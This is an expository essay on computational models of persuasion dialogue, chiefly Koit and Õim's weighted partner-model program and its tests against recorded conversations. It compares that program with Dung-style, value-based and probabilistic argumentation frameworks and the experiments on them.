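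Koit and Õim compare their enticing tactic to convincing, their persuading tactic to suggestion and their threatening tactic to command. The last comparison is doubtful, because a blackmailer can threaten someone without having authority over them, and an officer can give a command without mentioning a punishment. "Ordering", which Koit and Õim left out of their list, would match command better.

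In negotiation research, a strategy can combine several tactics at once. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, describe software agents that buy and sell services, such as a credit check on a customer. A tactic here is a function that proposes a value for one issue, such as the price, based on one criterion, such as the time left or the other side's behaviour. The agent weights each tactic's proposal and adds them up. Its strategy is how it changes those weights over time.

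Suppose a buyer's agent has one tactic that imitates the seller and proposes £500, and another that is based on the deadline and proposes £700. Early on, the agent gives three quarters of the weight to imitation and offers £550. Close to the deadline it reverses the weights and, if the two proposals have stayed the same, offers £650. Koit and Õim's strategy can't shift gradually like this, because A follows one tactic at a time. Its tactics would also be harder to average than prices, because there is no obvious sentence halfway between an enticement and a threat.

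*Assessing debate strategies via computational agents* describes a program that debates topics such as capital punishment with students. The program makes decisions at three levels, which the paper takes from earlier work by Moore. At the first level it decides whether to stay with the current point or change the subject, and at the second whether to build its own case or demolish the user's. The paper calls these two levels strategies. At the third level, which the paper calls tactics, the program selects a particular move, such as the best reason to give when the user asks "why?".

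The program works in the opposite direction to Koit and Õim's arrangement, although the two sound similar. Koit and Õim's A starts with a strategy and uses it to choose a tactic. The program first looks for a suitable move at the third level and considers the two strategic levels only if it finds none, so a strategy here is a fallback.

In Black's thesis on dialogues in which agents inquire into a question together, a protocol specifies which moves are legal and a strategy selects exactly one of them. In Koit and Õim's model, the tactic makes this selection. A strategy as Koit described it in 1988 could, unlike Black's, leave a speaker with several suitable moves. She gave this as a difference from strategies in game theory.

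"Strategy" can also mean a category of techniques, with no rule for when to use them or when to stop. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) proposes a taxonomy of seven such strategies and 42 techniques that people use to influence one another in conversation.

In recent experiments with chatbots, "strategy" often means a single method of influence that the experimenters write into the chatbot's instructions. "Prompted technique" is a clearer name for this. A prompted technique resembles one of Koit and Õim's tactics, because it specifies what kind of argument to make. If an experiment finds that a "strategy" of stressing benefits works, the result is evidence about that kind of argument, but it does not show whether the chatbot would have done better by changing its approach after the user refused twice.

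### Changing one part without the other

The distinction helps a designer separate decisions about the whole conversation from decisions about a single turn. A limit of three refusals, for example, belongs in the strategy because it applies whichever tactic the program is using. A designer can also add a tactic without rewriting the loop. Koit and Õim planned to use their program as a communication trainer, in which a student practises against a computer that keeps to one tactic. The program must therefore be able to hold the tactic fixed while the rest of the conversation varies.

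But the separation is incomplete. A designer who wants a program that never threatens might delete the threatening tactic. The enticing tactic would still contain its check on the punishment for refusing, and that check would produce a threat if "decrease" were changed to "increase". The designer would also have to remove the check and any sentences that stress the punishment. The tactics also overlap considerably. Enticing and persuading both include replies that play down harm and unpleasantness, so an observer who reads only one such reply can't tell which tactic produced it.

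An operator using a large language model may specify only a tactic, such as stressing the benefits of a petition. An operator who also wants the model to stop after a clear refusal has to include that in the instructions or enforce it with separate software.

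## How does the model handle a refusal, and do real conversations match it?

When a conversation starts, the program's partner model predicts that the user will say yes. If the user refuses, at least one weight in the model must be wrong. The program assumes it is the weight for the aspect the user has just complained about, and corrects only that one.

Koit and Õim described the correction in 2004. The program moves the weight just far enough for the reasoning procedure to predict a refusal, so that one more unit in favour of D would change the prediction back to agreement. It then picks a sentence to supply that unit. In the first version of the program, every argument is worth exactly one unit, so the program normally predicts that its next sentence will succeed. If the user refuses again, it corrects the weight again and picks another sentence.

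A user may also refuse without giving a reason, in which case the program lowers its estimate of the title aspect of its current tactic. In one conversation in *A computational model of argumentation in agreement negotiation processes*, the user asks only "Why me?" while the program is enticing her, so it lowers its estimate of how pleasant she finds the trip.

The program tracks all this in an information state, a record of how the conversation stands. The private part contains the partner model, the current tactic, the reasoning procedure the program is trying to start in the user, and the sentences it can still use. It also contains a stack of aspects, with the title aspect at the bottom. If the user complains that D is unpleasant while the program is stressing its usefulness, the program puts unpleasantness on top of usefulness in the stack. The shared part contains the reasoning procedures,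 the tactics and everything the two sides have said.

### The Venice conversation in numbers

The enticing conversation that Koit and Õim published in 2000 illustrates the rule. The partner model starts with a pleasantness of 10 and an unpleasantness of 4, and WISH calculates 16 points for the trip and 14 against it. The program predicts that the user will agree and asks whether they want to go. The user refuses four times before agreeing.

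| User's complaint | Correction | For and against | Program's argument | New weight | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trip is not interesting | Pleasant from 10 to 8 | 14 and 14 | The user can meet interesting people | Pleasant 9 | 15 and 14 |
| What is so pleasant about it? | Pleasant from 9 to 8 | 14 and 14 | Italy has many nice men | Pleasant 9 | 15 and 14 |
| The trip is too intense | Unpleasant from 4 to 5 | 15 and 15 | The company will pay all expenses | Unpleasant 4 | 15 and 14 |
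| The user doesn't like to travel | Unpleasant from 4 to 5 | 15 and 15 | The user can go by plane | Unpleasant 4 | 15 and 14 |

The first correction stops at 8, where the two sides tie and WISH predicts a refusal. The third complaint concerns unpleasantness, so the program leaves pleasantness at 9 and raises unpleasantness until the totals tie at 15.

The last column is the same in every row. After each of its four arguments, the program models the user with a pleasantness of 9 and an unpleasantness of 4, and predicts a yes. The first three predictions are wrong and the fourth is right, but nothing in the model distinguishes the fourth argument from the first. In the partner model, the user even likes the trip slightly less when finally agreeing than when first approached, because pleasantness has dropped from 10 to 9.

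The rule makes the program's estimates optimistic, since it always assumes that the user refused by a narrow margin. Suppose another user has the same weights but gives the trip a pleasantness of 0. This user has 6 points for the trip and 14 against it, and would need nine arguments about pleasantness before agreeing. After the first refusal, the program would still set pleasantness at 8, as it did above, and expect one argument to be enough. After two arguments, the user's actual pleasantness would be 2, while the partner model would show 9.

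Koit and Õim also published a conversation in which the program threatens instead. The user makes the same four complaints in the same order, and after the fourth the program apologises and gives up. The two conversations only illustrate the program's rules and don't show that enticing works better than threatening, because in both the user followed a simple plan of complaining about too little pleasantness and then about unpleasantness. The update rule doesn't explain the different endings, because the threatening program could have answered the fourth complaint with one more argument, as the enticing program did. It may have had no suitable sentence left.

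The rule also can't handle one case in the threatening conversation. When the user says that the trip is not interesting, the program lowers pleasantness from 10 to 0. Usefulness (4) and the punishment for refusing (8) still add up to 12, while unpleasantness (4) and harmfulness (6) add up to 10. If MUST, the procedure used here, adds the weights in roughly the same way as WISH, the model still predicts that the user will agree. Weights can't go below zero, so lowering pleasantness alone can't account for the refusal.

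Sometimes two different corrections would account for the same refusal. Suppose a boss orders an employee to drive a van without the required licence. The drive scores 4 for unpleasantness and 6 for harmfulness, the boss's punishment for refusing scores 3, and the police fine for driving scores 5. WISH predicts a refusal if pleasantness is between 5 and 7, because the boss's threat is then too weak to overcome the 10 points against driving. Between 8 and 10 the employee obeys, since WISH never reaches the fine. Between 11 and 15 WISH predicts a refusal again, because the employee then considers the fine. Koit and Õim tell the program to choose what they call the worst case, which here is a pleasantness of 7.

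### Answering a complaint with a different argument

The program can respond to a complaint about one aspect with an argument about another. In a second example from 2014, Koit and Õim's program persuades a user to become a vegetarian. The partner model starts with a pleasantness of 5, an unpleasantness of 4, a usefulness of 6 and a harmfulness of 2, giving 11 points for the change and 6 against it. When the user says they like animal food, the program raises unpleasantness from 4 to 9, which ties the totals at 11. It then replies that doctors argue for vegetarian food. This raises usefulness to 7, and the prediction becomes yes.

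The arithmetic works because a point of usefulness cancels a point of unpleasantness. But in an actual conversation, the user objects about taste and gets a reply about health. The user's next objection, that meat contains many useful ingredients, does concern health, but the objection about taste remains unanswered.

These numbers don't fit the version of NEEDED that Koit and Õim published in 2004, in which usefulness can't make up for unpleasantness unless the action is obligatory. Vegetarianism is not obligatory in the example, so under that version an unpleasantness of 5 would have been enough to explain the refusal, and no argument about usefulness could have reversed it. The example seems to simply compare totals instead, as WISH does.

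### A call about gingersnaps

So far the only weights have been those in the partner model, because the program can't see what the user really thinks. In 2019 Koit assigned two sets of weights to a recorded phone call between a mother and her son, one for what the mother believes her son thinks and one for what he actually thinks. The mother is A, the son is B, and the action D is baking gingersnaps.

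In Koit's analysis, the mother believes her son would enjoy baking, and gives it a weight of 6 for pleasantness and 2 for unpleasantness. She gives usefulness and harmfulness a weight of 1 each, and expects no punishment if he refuses. The son's own weights are 1 for pleasantness, 5 for unpleasantness, 2 for usefulness, 1 for harmfulness and 1 for punishment. Baking counts as obligatory in both sets, because a son should do what his mother asks. The mother entices him throughout, so only the pleasantness weight changes.

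| What the mother brings up | Pleasantness in her model | Son's actual pleasantness | Son's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal itself | 6 | 1 | Perhaps not |
| Glazing the biscuits | 3 | 2 | No |
| Taking them to his grandmother | 3 | 3 | He doesn't want to |
| She will be out of the house | 3 | 4 | He will go and buy the dough |
| He could have a coffee at a café on the way | 4 | 5 | OK |
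| There are strawberries and raspberries in the fridge | 5 | 6 | Yes |

After each of the three refusals, the mother lowers her estimate to 2, and her next argument raises it to 3. She assumes her son is reasoning from his wishes, but he finds baking more unpleasant than pleasant, so he can't start WISH and uses NEEDED instead. At first he has 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 points for baking and 5 + 1 = 6 against. The glazing and the grandmother bring the total for baking to 6, which is a tie. The prospect of having the house to himself brings it to 7, and he agrees.

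At this point he still finds baking more unpleasant than pleasant. He begins to want to bake only when his mother suggests the coffee, which makes the two weights equal at 5, and the 2019 version of WISH can start from a tie. At the end of the call, the mother's model still has his unpleasantness at 2, while his own weight is 5. She has persuaded him without learning how much he dislikes baking, and for most of the call she was wrong about how he was reasoning. Koit concludes that A can convince B without a complete picture of B. The two models move closer together during a conversation but generally don't become equal.

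The call shows how this can happen in the model, but it is weaker evidence about the mother and son. Koit worked out both sets of weights from the transcript and says that an outside observer can hardly determine such values exactly. The son's "actual" weights are therefore also estimates, and Koit made them knowing when the son would give in. Small changes would alter the result. If the son expected no punishment, as his mother assumes, his totals after the third argument would tie at 6, and the model would predict another refusal when he actually agreed.

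The transcript also allows a simpler explanation, that the son objected only to baking straight away. He first responds to the proposal by asking whether his mother means just now. His last refusal contains the Estonian word for "now" again, although the English translation leaves it out. He then asks whether she means after she comes home, and agrees when she says she means while she is out. Koit treats her answer as an argument about pleasantness, because the son presumably likes being alone in the house. The model has no weight for when an action takes place, so an analyst has to translate an objection about timing into one of the existing aspects.

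Unlike the program, the mother also keeps arguing after her son has agreed, first with the coffee and then with the berries. A parent may have good reason to continue, since a son who has agreed reluctantly on the phone might not bake anything. Koit's analysis covers his decision but not whether he baked.

### How a conversation gets stuck

The update rule works well as long as the user keeps raising different aspects. If the user repeats one complaint, the program calculates the same correction each time and the partner model stops changing. Koit and Õim distinguish two situations in which the model is unchanged after two exchanges. At a "dead point", the model predicts that the user will refuse, and the program changes its tactic or gives up. In an "endless dialogue", the model predicts that the user will agree, so the program, which can use each sentence only once, continues until one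 side runs out of sentences.

The definitions do not specify when the program checks the model. If it checks immediately after a correction, the model normally predicts a refusal, so every repeated complaint would lead to a dead point. The distinction between a dead point and an endless dialogue makes more sense if the program checks after choosing its next argument. On that reading, the Venice user was in an endless dialogue from the second argument onward, and it ended only because the user agreed.

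A dead point occurs when one more argument isn't enough. This can happen because WISH has a starting condition as well as a comparison of totals. Suppose a trip has a pleasantness of 10, an unpleasantness of 4, a usefulness of 5 and a harmfulness of 3, with no duties or punishments. The program predicts a yes by 15 to 7. When the user says that the trip is not pleasant, the program lowers pleasantness to 2, which ties the totals at 7. One argument raises pleasantness to 3 and the total in favour to 8, but WISH still can't start because pleasantness is below the unpleasantness of 4. The trip's usefulness makes this worse, because the more useful the trip is, the further pleasantness has to fall to explain the refusal.

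Koit and Õim list three ways for a "malicious" user to defeat the program:

- Say that D isn't pleasant enough when the program is enticing, or isn't useful enough when it is persuading. The correction may then push the weight below the level at which the reasoning procedure can start.
- Choose one aspect and keep complaining about it. If the program has fewer replies on that subject than the user has complaints, it will give up.
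- Wait until the partner model already predicts a refusal, and then point out how unpleasant or harmful D is.

The third method is hard to use deliberately, because the user can't see the partner model. The programmer can counter the first two by giving the program more sentences. If the menu offers the user ten complaints about harm, for example, the program should have at least ten replies that play harm down. This works only with a fixed menu, since a user who types freely can keep complaining indefinitely.

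A user who wants to keep the conversation going can instead complain about something other than the title aspect. Citing a lack of resources works with every tactic. Citing a lack of usefulness works when the program is enticing or threatening, and citing a lack of pleasantness works when it is persuading or threatening.

"Malicious" is a strange word for some of these users, because someone who dislikes travelling and says so five times is being consistent. How long the program can continue such a conversation depends on how many sentences its programmer wrote, and little on whether any of them answers the user's concern.

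### Tests with six volunteers

Six volunteers tried the program. In the tests that Koit and Õim report in most detail, the program played A and generated its initial picture of the user at random. At first, the only restriction was that this picture had to allow the chosen reasoning procedure to start.

With this setting, the negative weights in 65% of the conversations had grown so large compared with the positive ones that the program could no longer reach a partner model that predicted a yes. For example, a random model might have a pleasantness of 5, an unpleasantness of 4 and a harmfulness of 10. WISH can start, but it compares 5 with 14, so the program would need ten successful arguments to reach a yes, even if the user raised no objections in the meantime.

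Koit and Õim then required the starting model to predict a yes. They report that the situation "improved considerably" but give no new percentage. They defend the restriction by pointing out that people making a request also assume the other person will agree, and look for further arguments only after a refusal.

This result concerns the program's calculations, so it reveals very little about the volunteers. A conversation counted as hopeless if the program could not reach a favourable partner model, whatever the user thought of Venice. The new restriction changed the program's starting assumptions but not the user's preferences. It kept the program from giving up early, which is useful in a system for practising arguments, but this doesn't show that the arguments became more convincing. Koit and Õim do not report how many conversations they counted or how often the volunteers agreed.

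As a communication trainer, the program can take either role. A student who plays A tries to persuade a computer that follows one reasoning procedure. This consistency could help a beginner, who would otherwise face a partner who changes approach unpredictably. Koit and Õim thought such software could improve people's skill in arguing. But they had not tested whether anyone learned from it, because they wanted to add proper language analysis and generation before training real users.

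### Recorded calls and conversations

The tests could not show whether people argue the way the model describes, so Koit and Õim searched the Estonian Dialogue Corpus for sequences of proposals, objections and replies that fitted the model. The corpus contains transcribed conversations, most of which University of Tartu researchers recorded in real situations. Suitable examples were hard to find because in most of the conversations people are asking for information, and Koit and Õim did not record new ones for the purpose.

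Koit and Õim examined 36 calls from clients to travel agencies, expecting the agents to press for an immediate booking. Most clients simply wanted information. Only four calls contained any argumentation, and none of the agents' attempts to persuade ended with the client agreeing to book. In one call, an agent rang a client back to offer a trip to a water park and gave several points in its favour, but the client put off the decision.

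The clients also gave the agents little feedback. They said things like "I see" and "uhuh" while the agent talked, and then postponed the decision. The update rule depends on B naming an aspect, or at least refusing, after each argument. In these calls, the agent had to present a whole series of arguments before learning anything about their effect.

Sales clerks tried harder in the calls Koit examined in *Argumentation in Negotiation Dialogues*. Clerks from a training company made 44 calls offering courses to managers and staff at other organisations. Fourteen calls were unusable, for instance because the clerk had a wrong number or the right person was away. The other 30 gave the following results.

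| Type of call | Calls | Agreed | Agreed with reservations | Refused | Postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Later contact | 24 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

First contacts averaged 88 turns and later ones 94, and the longest call took 264. The clerks spent much of this time on small talk and questions. One asked how the customer's trips had gone, and Koit observes that such a friendly opening makes it harder for the customer to refuse later. Another, offering a course for people responsible for international contacts, asked whether the customer's firm had any such staff. Questions like these let a clerk learn about the customer before choosing an argument, whereas the update rule uses only refusals.

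One exchange closely follows the persuading tactic for cases where B lacks a resource. A customer says the firm has no room for a course because its only classroom has become a computer room. The clerk replies that the staff could come to the training company instead, and that the rent for a room there isn't very high. In the transcript, the customer then yawns. Under the model, the reply would have its usual effect, but the customer seems unmoved.

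Another customer gave an answer that the model can't represent. The customer's firm had chosen a competitor for its long training programme, but the customer wanted to register one person for a public speaking course. A customer who rejects most of an offer but accepts a small part has changed D during the conversation, which is closer to bargaining.

Koit judged postponed decisions differently in two papers. In 2006 Koit considered a postponement a good result for the clerk, because it showed that the arguments were reasonable and the customer needed time to weigh them. In 2011 Koit wrote that the clerks do not achieve their communicative goal, since most calls end in postponement. The second description is safer, because "Call me later" can be a polite refusal as well as a sign that the customer is thinking about it. The later calls give some indication of what happens next. Of these 24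 calls, all between people who had already been in contact, only three led to any kind of agreement and 20 led to another postponement.

A larger study by Koit in 2015 had a similar result. Of 52 telemarketing calls by clerks from a training company, only seven contained a final decision, for or against. Koit attributes this to timing, because the calls came from the beginning of negotiations and a decision typically takes many calls. The samples probably overlap, so the seven decisions can't be added to the four in the earlier study.

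Some customers did give reasons for refusing. The furniture-shop manager who turned unfriendly during the call told the clerk that she had only three people at work, that both her sales consultants were very well educated and that she had two degrees herself. In the model's terms, all three remarks lower the usefulness of the course. They also show her irritation with the clerk for suggesting that her staff needed training. The nine weights describe the course, so the model cannot represent her reaction to the person selling it.

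Clerks often responded to an objection by first agreeing with it. In one example from Koit's study of 51 telemarketing calls from 2018, a customer complains that the company offers nothing on project management, and the clerk agrees but adds that the company could teach it if someone ordered it. Eskor (2007), in *Suhtlusstrateegiad ja -taktikad müügivestlustes* ("Communicative strategies and tactics in telemarketing calls"), found a similar pattern in seven calls, which typically moved from introductions and polite attention to persuasion, then to a different angle, agreement with the client and arrangements for future contact. Changing the angle resembles a change of aspect or tactic in the model, but the model has no step in which A concedes a point to keep B talking.

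The conversations that matched the model most closely were between people who knew each other well. Koit and Õim analysed nine face-to-face conversations in which one acquaintance (A) wanted another (B) to do something. B usually answered a proposal with a refusal and a reason, A answered the reason, and the pattern repeated. In one conversation, A wanted to put B's personal data on an institute's website. B did not want to publicise the connection with the institute and kept replying that publication would be less useful or more harmful than A claimed. A could use each reason to choose the next argument, as the program does, but B had made no decision by the end.

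The speakers in these nine conversations enticed and persuaded one another but never threatened. For the travel and sales calls, Koit and Õim had already ruled out threats because the callers had official roles. The recordings therefore provide no support for the threatening tactic or for MUST. They also don't show that threats are rare in general, since none of the three groups has bosses talking to their own employees, the situation in the Venice example.

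### From a description to a test

Koit and Õim conclude that the recorded conversations run "in main lines" according to their persuading and enticing tactics, but concede that this is not verification in the mathematical sense. The face-to-face conversations and the exchange about the classroom support a modest version of this claim, that people sometimes name an aspect of an action when they refuse it and the other person sometimes responds to that aspect. The support for the model's weights is weaker. In 2019 Koit called it a big challenge to find starting weights that adequately describe a conversation, and an analyst who sees the whole transcript can usually adjust the weights until the procedure gives the right answers.

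A stricter test would fix the weights before the outcome is known. Researchers could ask people to rate how pleasant, useful or harmful an action seems to them, run the reasoning procedures on the ratings and then see whether those people agree to the action. Koit points out that users of the program don't have to follow the reasoning procedures or assign weights, so the model could well fail this test. The test would also only show whether the model predicts decisions.

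Neither the volunteers' conversations nor the recorded calls included a control group, so they can't show whether the program changes decisions. The one customer who agreed to a course in the 2006 study had been in contact with the company before and might have agreed anyway. To test the program's effect, researchers could make the same proposal to two groups of similar people and have the program argue with only one group. A third group could hear the program's sentences in random order, which would show whether correcting the partner model after each refusal adds to the effect of the arguments.

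## How do other models judge the strength of an argument for acting?

In the first version of Koit and Õim's program, each argument changes one weight by one point, and the partner model doesn't record which argument answers which. Suppose A wants B to cycle to work, and B objects that the main road is dangerous. If A replies that a new cycle path avoids the road, the program lowers the weight for harm by one point. But if A is right, the path removes the whole danger. If B then remembers that the path is closed for repairs, the whole danger comes back.

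Other models of argument represent these connections directly. Four arguments about cycling are enough to compare them:

- Fitness: B should cycle, because the exercise will improve B's health.
- Danger: B should not cycle, because the main road is dangerous.
- Path: a new cycle path avoids the main road.
- Closure: the path is closed for repairs.

### Arguments as points, attacks as arrows

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a theory based only on which arguments attack which, regardless of their content. In a diagram, each argument is a point and each attack is an arrow. A set of arguments defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by at least one member of the set.

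*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives the standard way to compute which arguments to accept. A program starts with an empty set, collects every argument that this set defends, and repeats the step with the new set until the set stops changing. In symbols, E₀ = ∅ and Eₖ₊₁ = Γ(Eₖ), where Γ(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. This final set is called the "grounded" set.

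Suppose danger attacks fitness, path attacks danger, and nobody has mentioned the closure yet. The computation takes three rounds:

1. Nothing attacks path, so even the empty set defends it. The set becomes {path}.
2. The only attacker of fitness is danger, and path attacks danger. The set becomes {path, fitness}.
3. Another round adds nothing, so the program stops.

The program rejects danger, because an accepted argument attacks it, so B should cycle. If someone mentions the closure, the program accepts closure in the first round and danger in the second. It rejects path and fitness, so B should not cycle. In a single chain like this, the side that makes the last argument wins. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) uses this rule for puzzles about witnesses who accuse one another of lying.

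A single chain is too simple for most choices. Fitness and danger support opposite actions, so each would naturally attack the other. With the path closed, the grounded set then contains only closure, and both fitness and danger are undecided. A more permissive version of the theory uses "preferred" sets, which are the largest sets that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. The two preferred sets here are {closure, fitness} and {closure, danger}. Both are defensible, and the arrows give B no reason to choose between them.

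### The parts of an argument for acting

Dung's theory also doesn't explain where the arrows come from. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, use a template for practical reasoning that helps with this. In their template, someone in a given situation should take an action to reach a result that promotes a value, meaning a general purpose such as health, safety or fairness. Fitness fits the template: B drives five kilometres to work each day, so B should cycle to get regular exercise, which promotes health.

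The template comes with a list of critical questions, each of which can produce an objection. Some of the main ones are these:

| Critical question | Possible objection to cycling |
|---|---|
| Is the situation as described? | B lives 25 kilometres away, not five |
| Can B do the action? | B has no bicycle |
| Will the action have this result? | B would use an electric bicycle and hardly pedal |
| Does the result promote the value? | B has a bad knee, and cycling would make it worse |
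| Is there another way to promote the value? | B could swim at lunchtime |
| Does the action damage another value? | The main road is dangerous |
| Does the action rule out something else worthwhile? | B could no longer give a colleague a lift |

Koit and Õim's weights cover some of these objections. The missing bicycle counts as a missing resource, and the dangerous road counts as a harm. But the objection about swimming does not fit naturally into the weights, because the model evaluates one action at a time.

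The questions also separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. If B says the office is 25 kilometres away, A can check the distance on a map. If B agrees with all of A's facts but thinks safety matters more than fitness, checking facts won't settle the disagreement.

### Two listeners, two decisions

In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon follows the philosopher Chaïm Perelman in holding that when people disagree about what to do, it is often impossible to show that either side is wrong. In his model, the strength of an argument therefore depends on the value it promotes and on how the listener ranks that value.

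A value-based framework keeps Dung's attack arrows and assigns a value to each argument. It also ranks the values for each kind of listener, or "audience". An attack succeeds unless the listener ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

Suppose A is trying to persuade two people, Nina and Tom, to cycle while the path is closed. The fitness argument promotes health and the danger argument promotes safety. Nina ranks health above safety, so the danger argument's attack on the fitness argument fails, while the reverse attack succeeds. She accepts the fitness argument and cycles. Tom ranks safety above health, so he accepts the danger argument and doesn't cycle. Neither has made a mistake. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon presents this as a rational way to choose between options that are equally tenable in Dung's theory.

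When the path reopens, Tom cycles too. The path argument states a fact, and facts usually rank above every value, so it defeats the danger argument for both listeners. No accepted argument then attacks the fitness argument, whatever Tom thinks about health and safety. A can therefore persuade both listeners without knowing how either ranks the two values.

The main weakness of ranking values is that the ranking doesn't show how much of each value is gained or lost. Nina would cycle even if the ride lasted two minutes and several cyclists had died on the road that year, because health ranks above safety however little health she gains. Koit and Õim's sums avoid this, since a large harm can outweigh a small benefit. Another limit, which *Preference-based argumentation* points out, is that each argument in Bench-Capon's theory promotes only one value. Cycling also saves money, but A would have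 to present this as a separate argument, and it would not strengthen the argument about fitness.

A listener may also have no ranking yet. Rahwan and colleagues note in their survey of negotiation that preferences may be incoherent, or unformed for unfamiliar products. Someone who has never cycled in traffic may not know how much safety matters to them there. A's arguments could then help form the ranking that decides whether those arguments succeed.

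### Degrees of belief

In Dung's theory an argument is accepted, rejected or undecided. The computer scientists Anthony Hunter and Matthias Thimm replace these three states with a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Polberg and Hunter (2017) explain in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* that a listener believes an argument if this number is above 0.5 and disbelieves it if it is below 0.5.

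The belief in an argument is the sum of the probabilities of every combination of arguments that includes it. Suppose Tom gives a probability of 0.7 to danger alone, 0.1 to fitness alone, 0.1 to both and 0.1 to neither. His belief in danger is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and his belief in fitness is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

Rules called postulates limit which combinations of these beliefs are allowed. According to the "rational" postulate, someone who believes an argument can't also believe an argument that it attacks. Since Tom believes danger, his belief in fitness can be at most 0.5. The stricter "coherent" postulate requires the two beliefs to add up to at most 1, so his belief in fitness can be at most 0.2. Researchers can test each postulate separately to help find where people depart from the theory.

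A degree of belief measures how far Tom accepts an argument, while one of Koit and Õim's weights measures how much a feature of cycling matters to him. In Polberg and Hunter's example, a doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may have a position that wins under the rules of the theory and still fail to convince the patient.

Another kind of probability describes what A doesn't know about B. In the "constellation" approach, A considers several possible diagrams of the arguments B has in mind and gives each a probability. Suppose the path is open, but A thinks there is only a 0.7 chance that B has heard of it. Fitness is in the grounded set if B knows about the path, but not otherwise, so A assigns a probability of 0.7 to B accepting fitness. Koit and Õim's partner model, with its single estimates, can't represent this. Because A is unsure whether B knows about the path, the obvious next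 step is to mention it.

### Where threats and duties fit

If B's employer threatens to take away B's parking space unless B cycles, Koit and Õim's model would record this as a punishment, separately from any duty to cycle.

In Dung's theory, the threat is another argument that attacks the argument about danger, just as the argument about fitness does. A value-based framework could assign the threat a value such as convenience, and a listener who ranks convenience highest would give in. But the framework would treat a truthful warning from A that the car park was about to close in the same way. A designer who wanted a program to avoid threats would have to label them separately. Similarly, a duty can be represented as a value that some listeners rank highly, but nothing marks it as different from other values.

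| Approach | Attacks between arguments | Motives | Uncertainty | Threats and duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koit and Õim | Not recorded | An amount for each | None | Separate weights |
| Dung | Arrows | None | An argument can be undecided | No special treatment |
| Practical reasoning template | Come from critical questions | One value per argument | B can question A's facts | Part of the situation, result or value |
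| Value-based framework | Arrows that can fail | Ranked values | An argument can be undecided | Only as values |
| Probabilistic approach | Arrows | None | Degrees of belief, or several possible diagrams | No special treatment |

These models can be combined. For example, a program could use arrows to work out whether the danger is real, and use weights only to compare the remaining harms and benefits.

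### Do people judge arguments this way?

Dung's theory was meant to capture how people argue, but for years researchers mostly tested it against their own intuitions about examples. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) tested it on 20 people they approached in offices, shopping malls and other places in Dubai. Each participant received 18 short problems. In one, a driver applies the brake, so the car slows down. The objection is that the brake fluid was empty, and the reply is that the car had just been serviced. Participants rated the original conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true).

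Average confidence was 5.9 when people saw the argument alone, 4.0 when they also saw the objection, and 5.2 when they saw the reply as well. The reply restored most, but not all, of the confidence that the objection had removed. In Dung's theory the recovery should be complete, because the argument is accepted both before the objection and after the reply.

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that seeing one objection prompts people to think of others. If so, A may do better not to mention the dangerous road, even with a good reply about the cycle path. A simpler explanation is that people still had some doubts about the original argument because the replies left them unsure about the objections. In a separate check with 18 people, the replies reduced confidence in the objections only from 5.1 to 4.1, where 4 means "as false as true".

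A second study, with 47 people, tested a case in which grounded and preferred sets lead to different conclusions. In the cycling example, two colleagues might disagree about whether the new path follows the river or the railway. They can't both be right, but either path would avoid the main road. The grounded set contains neither colleague's claim, so it can't restore the fitness argument. Every preferred set contains one of the two claims, and therefore the fitness argument too. Participants' confidence recovered about as much with two conflicting replies as with a single reply, which favours the preferred sets. But participants in both studies only had to judge what was true, not decide what to do.

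*Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, 2014) used more realistic texts and a theory that includes preferences between arguments. Each of 161 online participants read one of eight short texts. In the shorter version of each topic, two speakers disagree and the reader has a reason to trust the second more. For example, a politician claims that a region's citizens will be poorer after independence, and a financial expert presents a document showing that they won't. The theory favours the expert's argument. The longer version adds information that weakens the second speaker's case, such as newer research that disputes the document, and the theory then favours neither side.

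| Topic | Shorter text: agreed with second speaker | Longer text: could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50.0% | 63.2% |
| Politics | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| Buying a used car | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Romance | 68.8% | 16.0% |

The most common answer matched the theory in seven of the eight texts. The exception was the longer text about romance, where 48.0% agreed with the first speaker. Only about 20 people responded to each text, so one person changes a figure by about five percentage points.

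People also used their own knowledge. The shorter texts about the weather and the used car have the same logical form, but 45.0% were undecided about the weather and 31.8% about the car. One participant explained that "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." The romance text fits the theory even less well. The theory predicts that readers will agree with the second speaker because they find that speaker more trustworthy. Most readers of the shorter version did agree with the second speaker, but their median agreement that this speaker was more trustworthy was only 2 out of 7.

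In these experiments, the researchers decided which arguments attacked which, while Polberg and Hunter asked their participants to judge this. They wrote two five-step dialogues about flu vaccines and collected 40 responses to each from a total of 69 people. At every step, participants rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-level scale and said whether one statement was a reason for or against another.

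People often saw different connections between statements from the ones the researchers intended. The first dialogue opens with the claim that hospital staff don't need flu shots. The other speaker answers that staff are exposed to the virus a lot, so the shots would be good for them. At this step, 18 of the 40 participants saw the answer as an attack on the claim, and another 18 saw it as support. Polberg and Hunter attribute this to initial confusion about the task, and most participants later saw an attack. But some of them agreed with both statements because they took the claim to mean that nobody should force staff to have the shots, which is compatible with the shots being good for them. By the end of the dialogue, only 30% had identified all the intended attacks.

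The participants generally avoided believing two conflicting statements, as the rational postulate requires. They were less likely to follow rules that require a reason in the dialogue for every disbelief, probably because they had reasons they didn't mention. Most used at least four levels of agreement, so three states were too few to describe their views.

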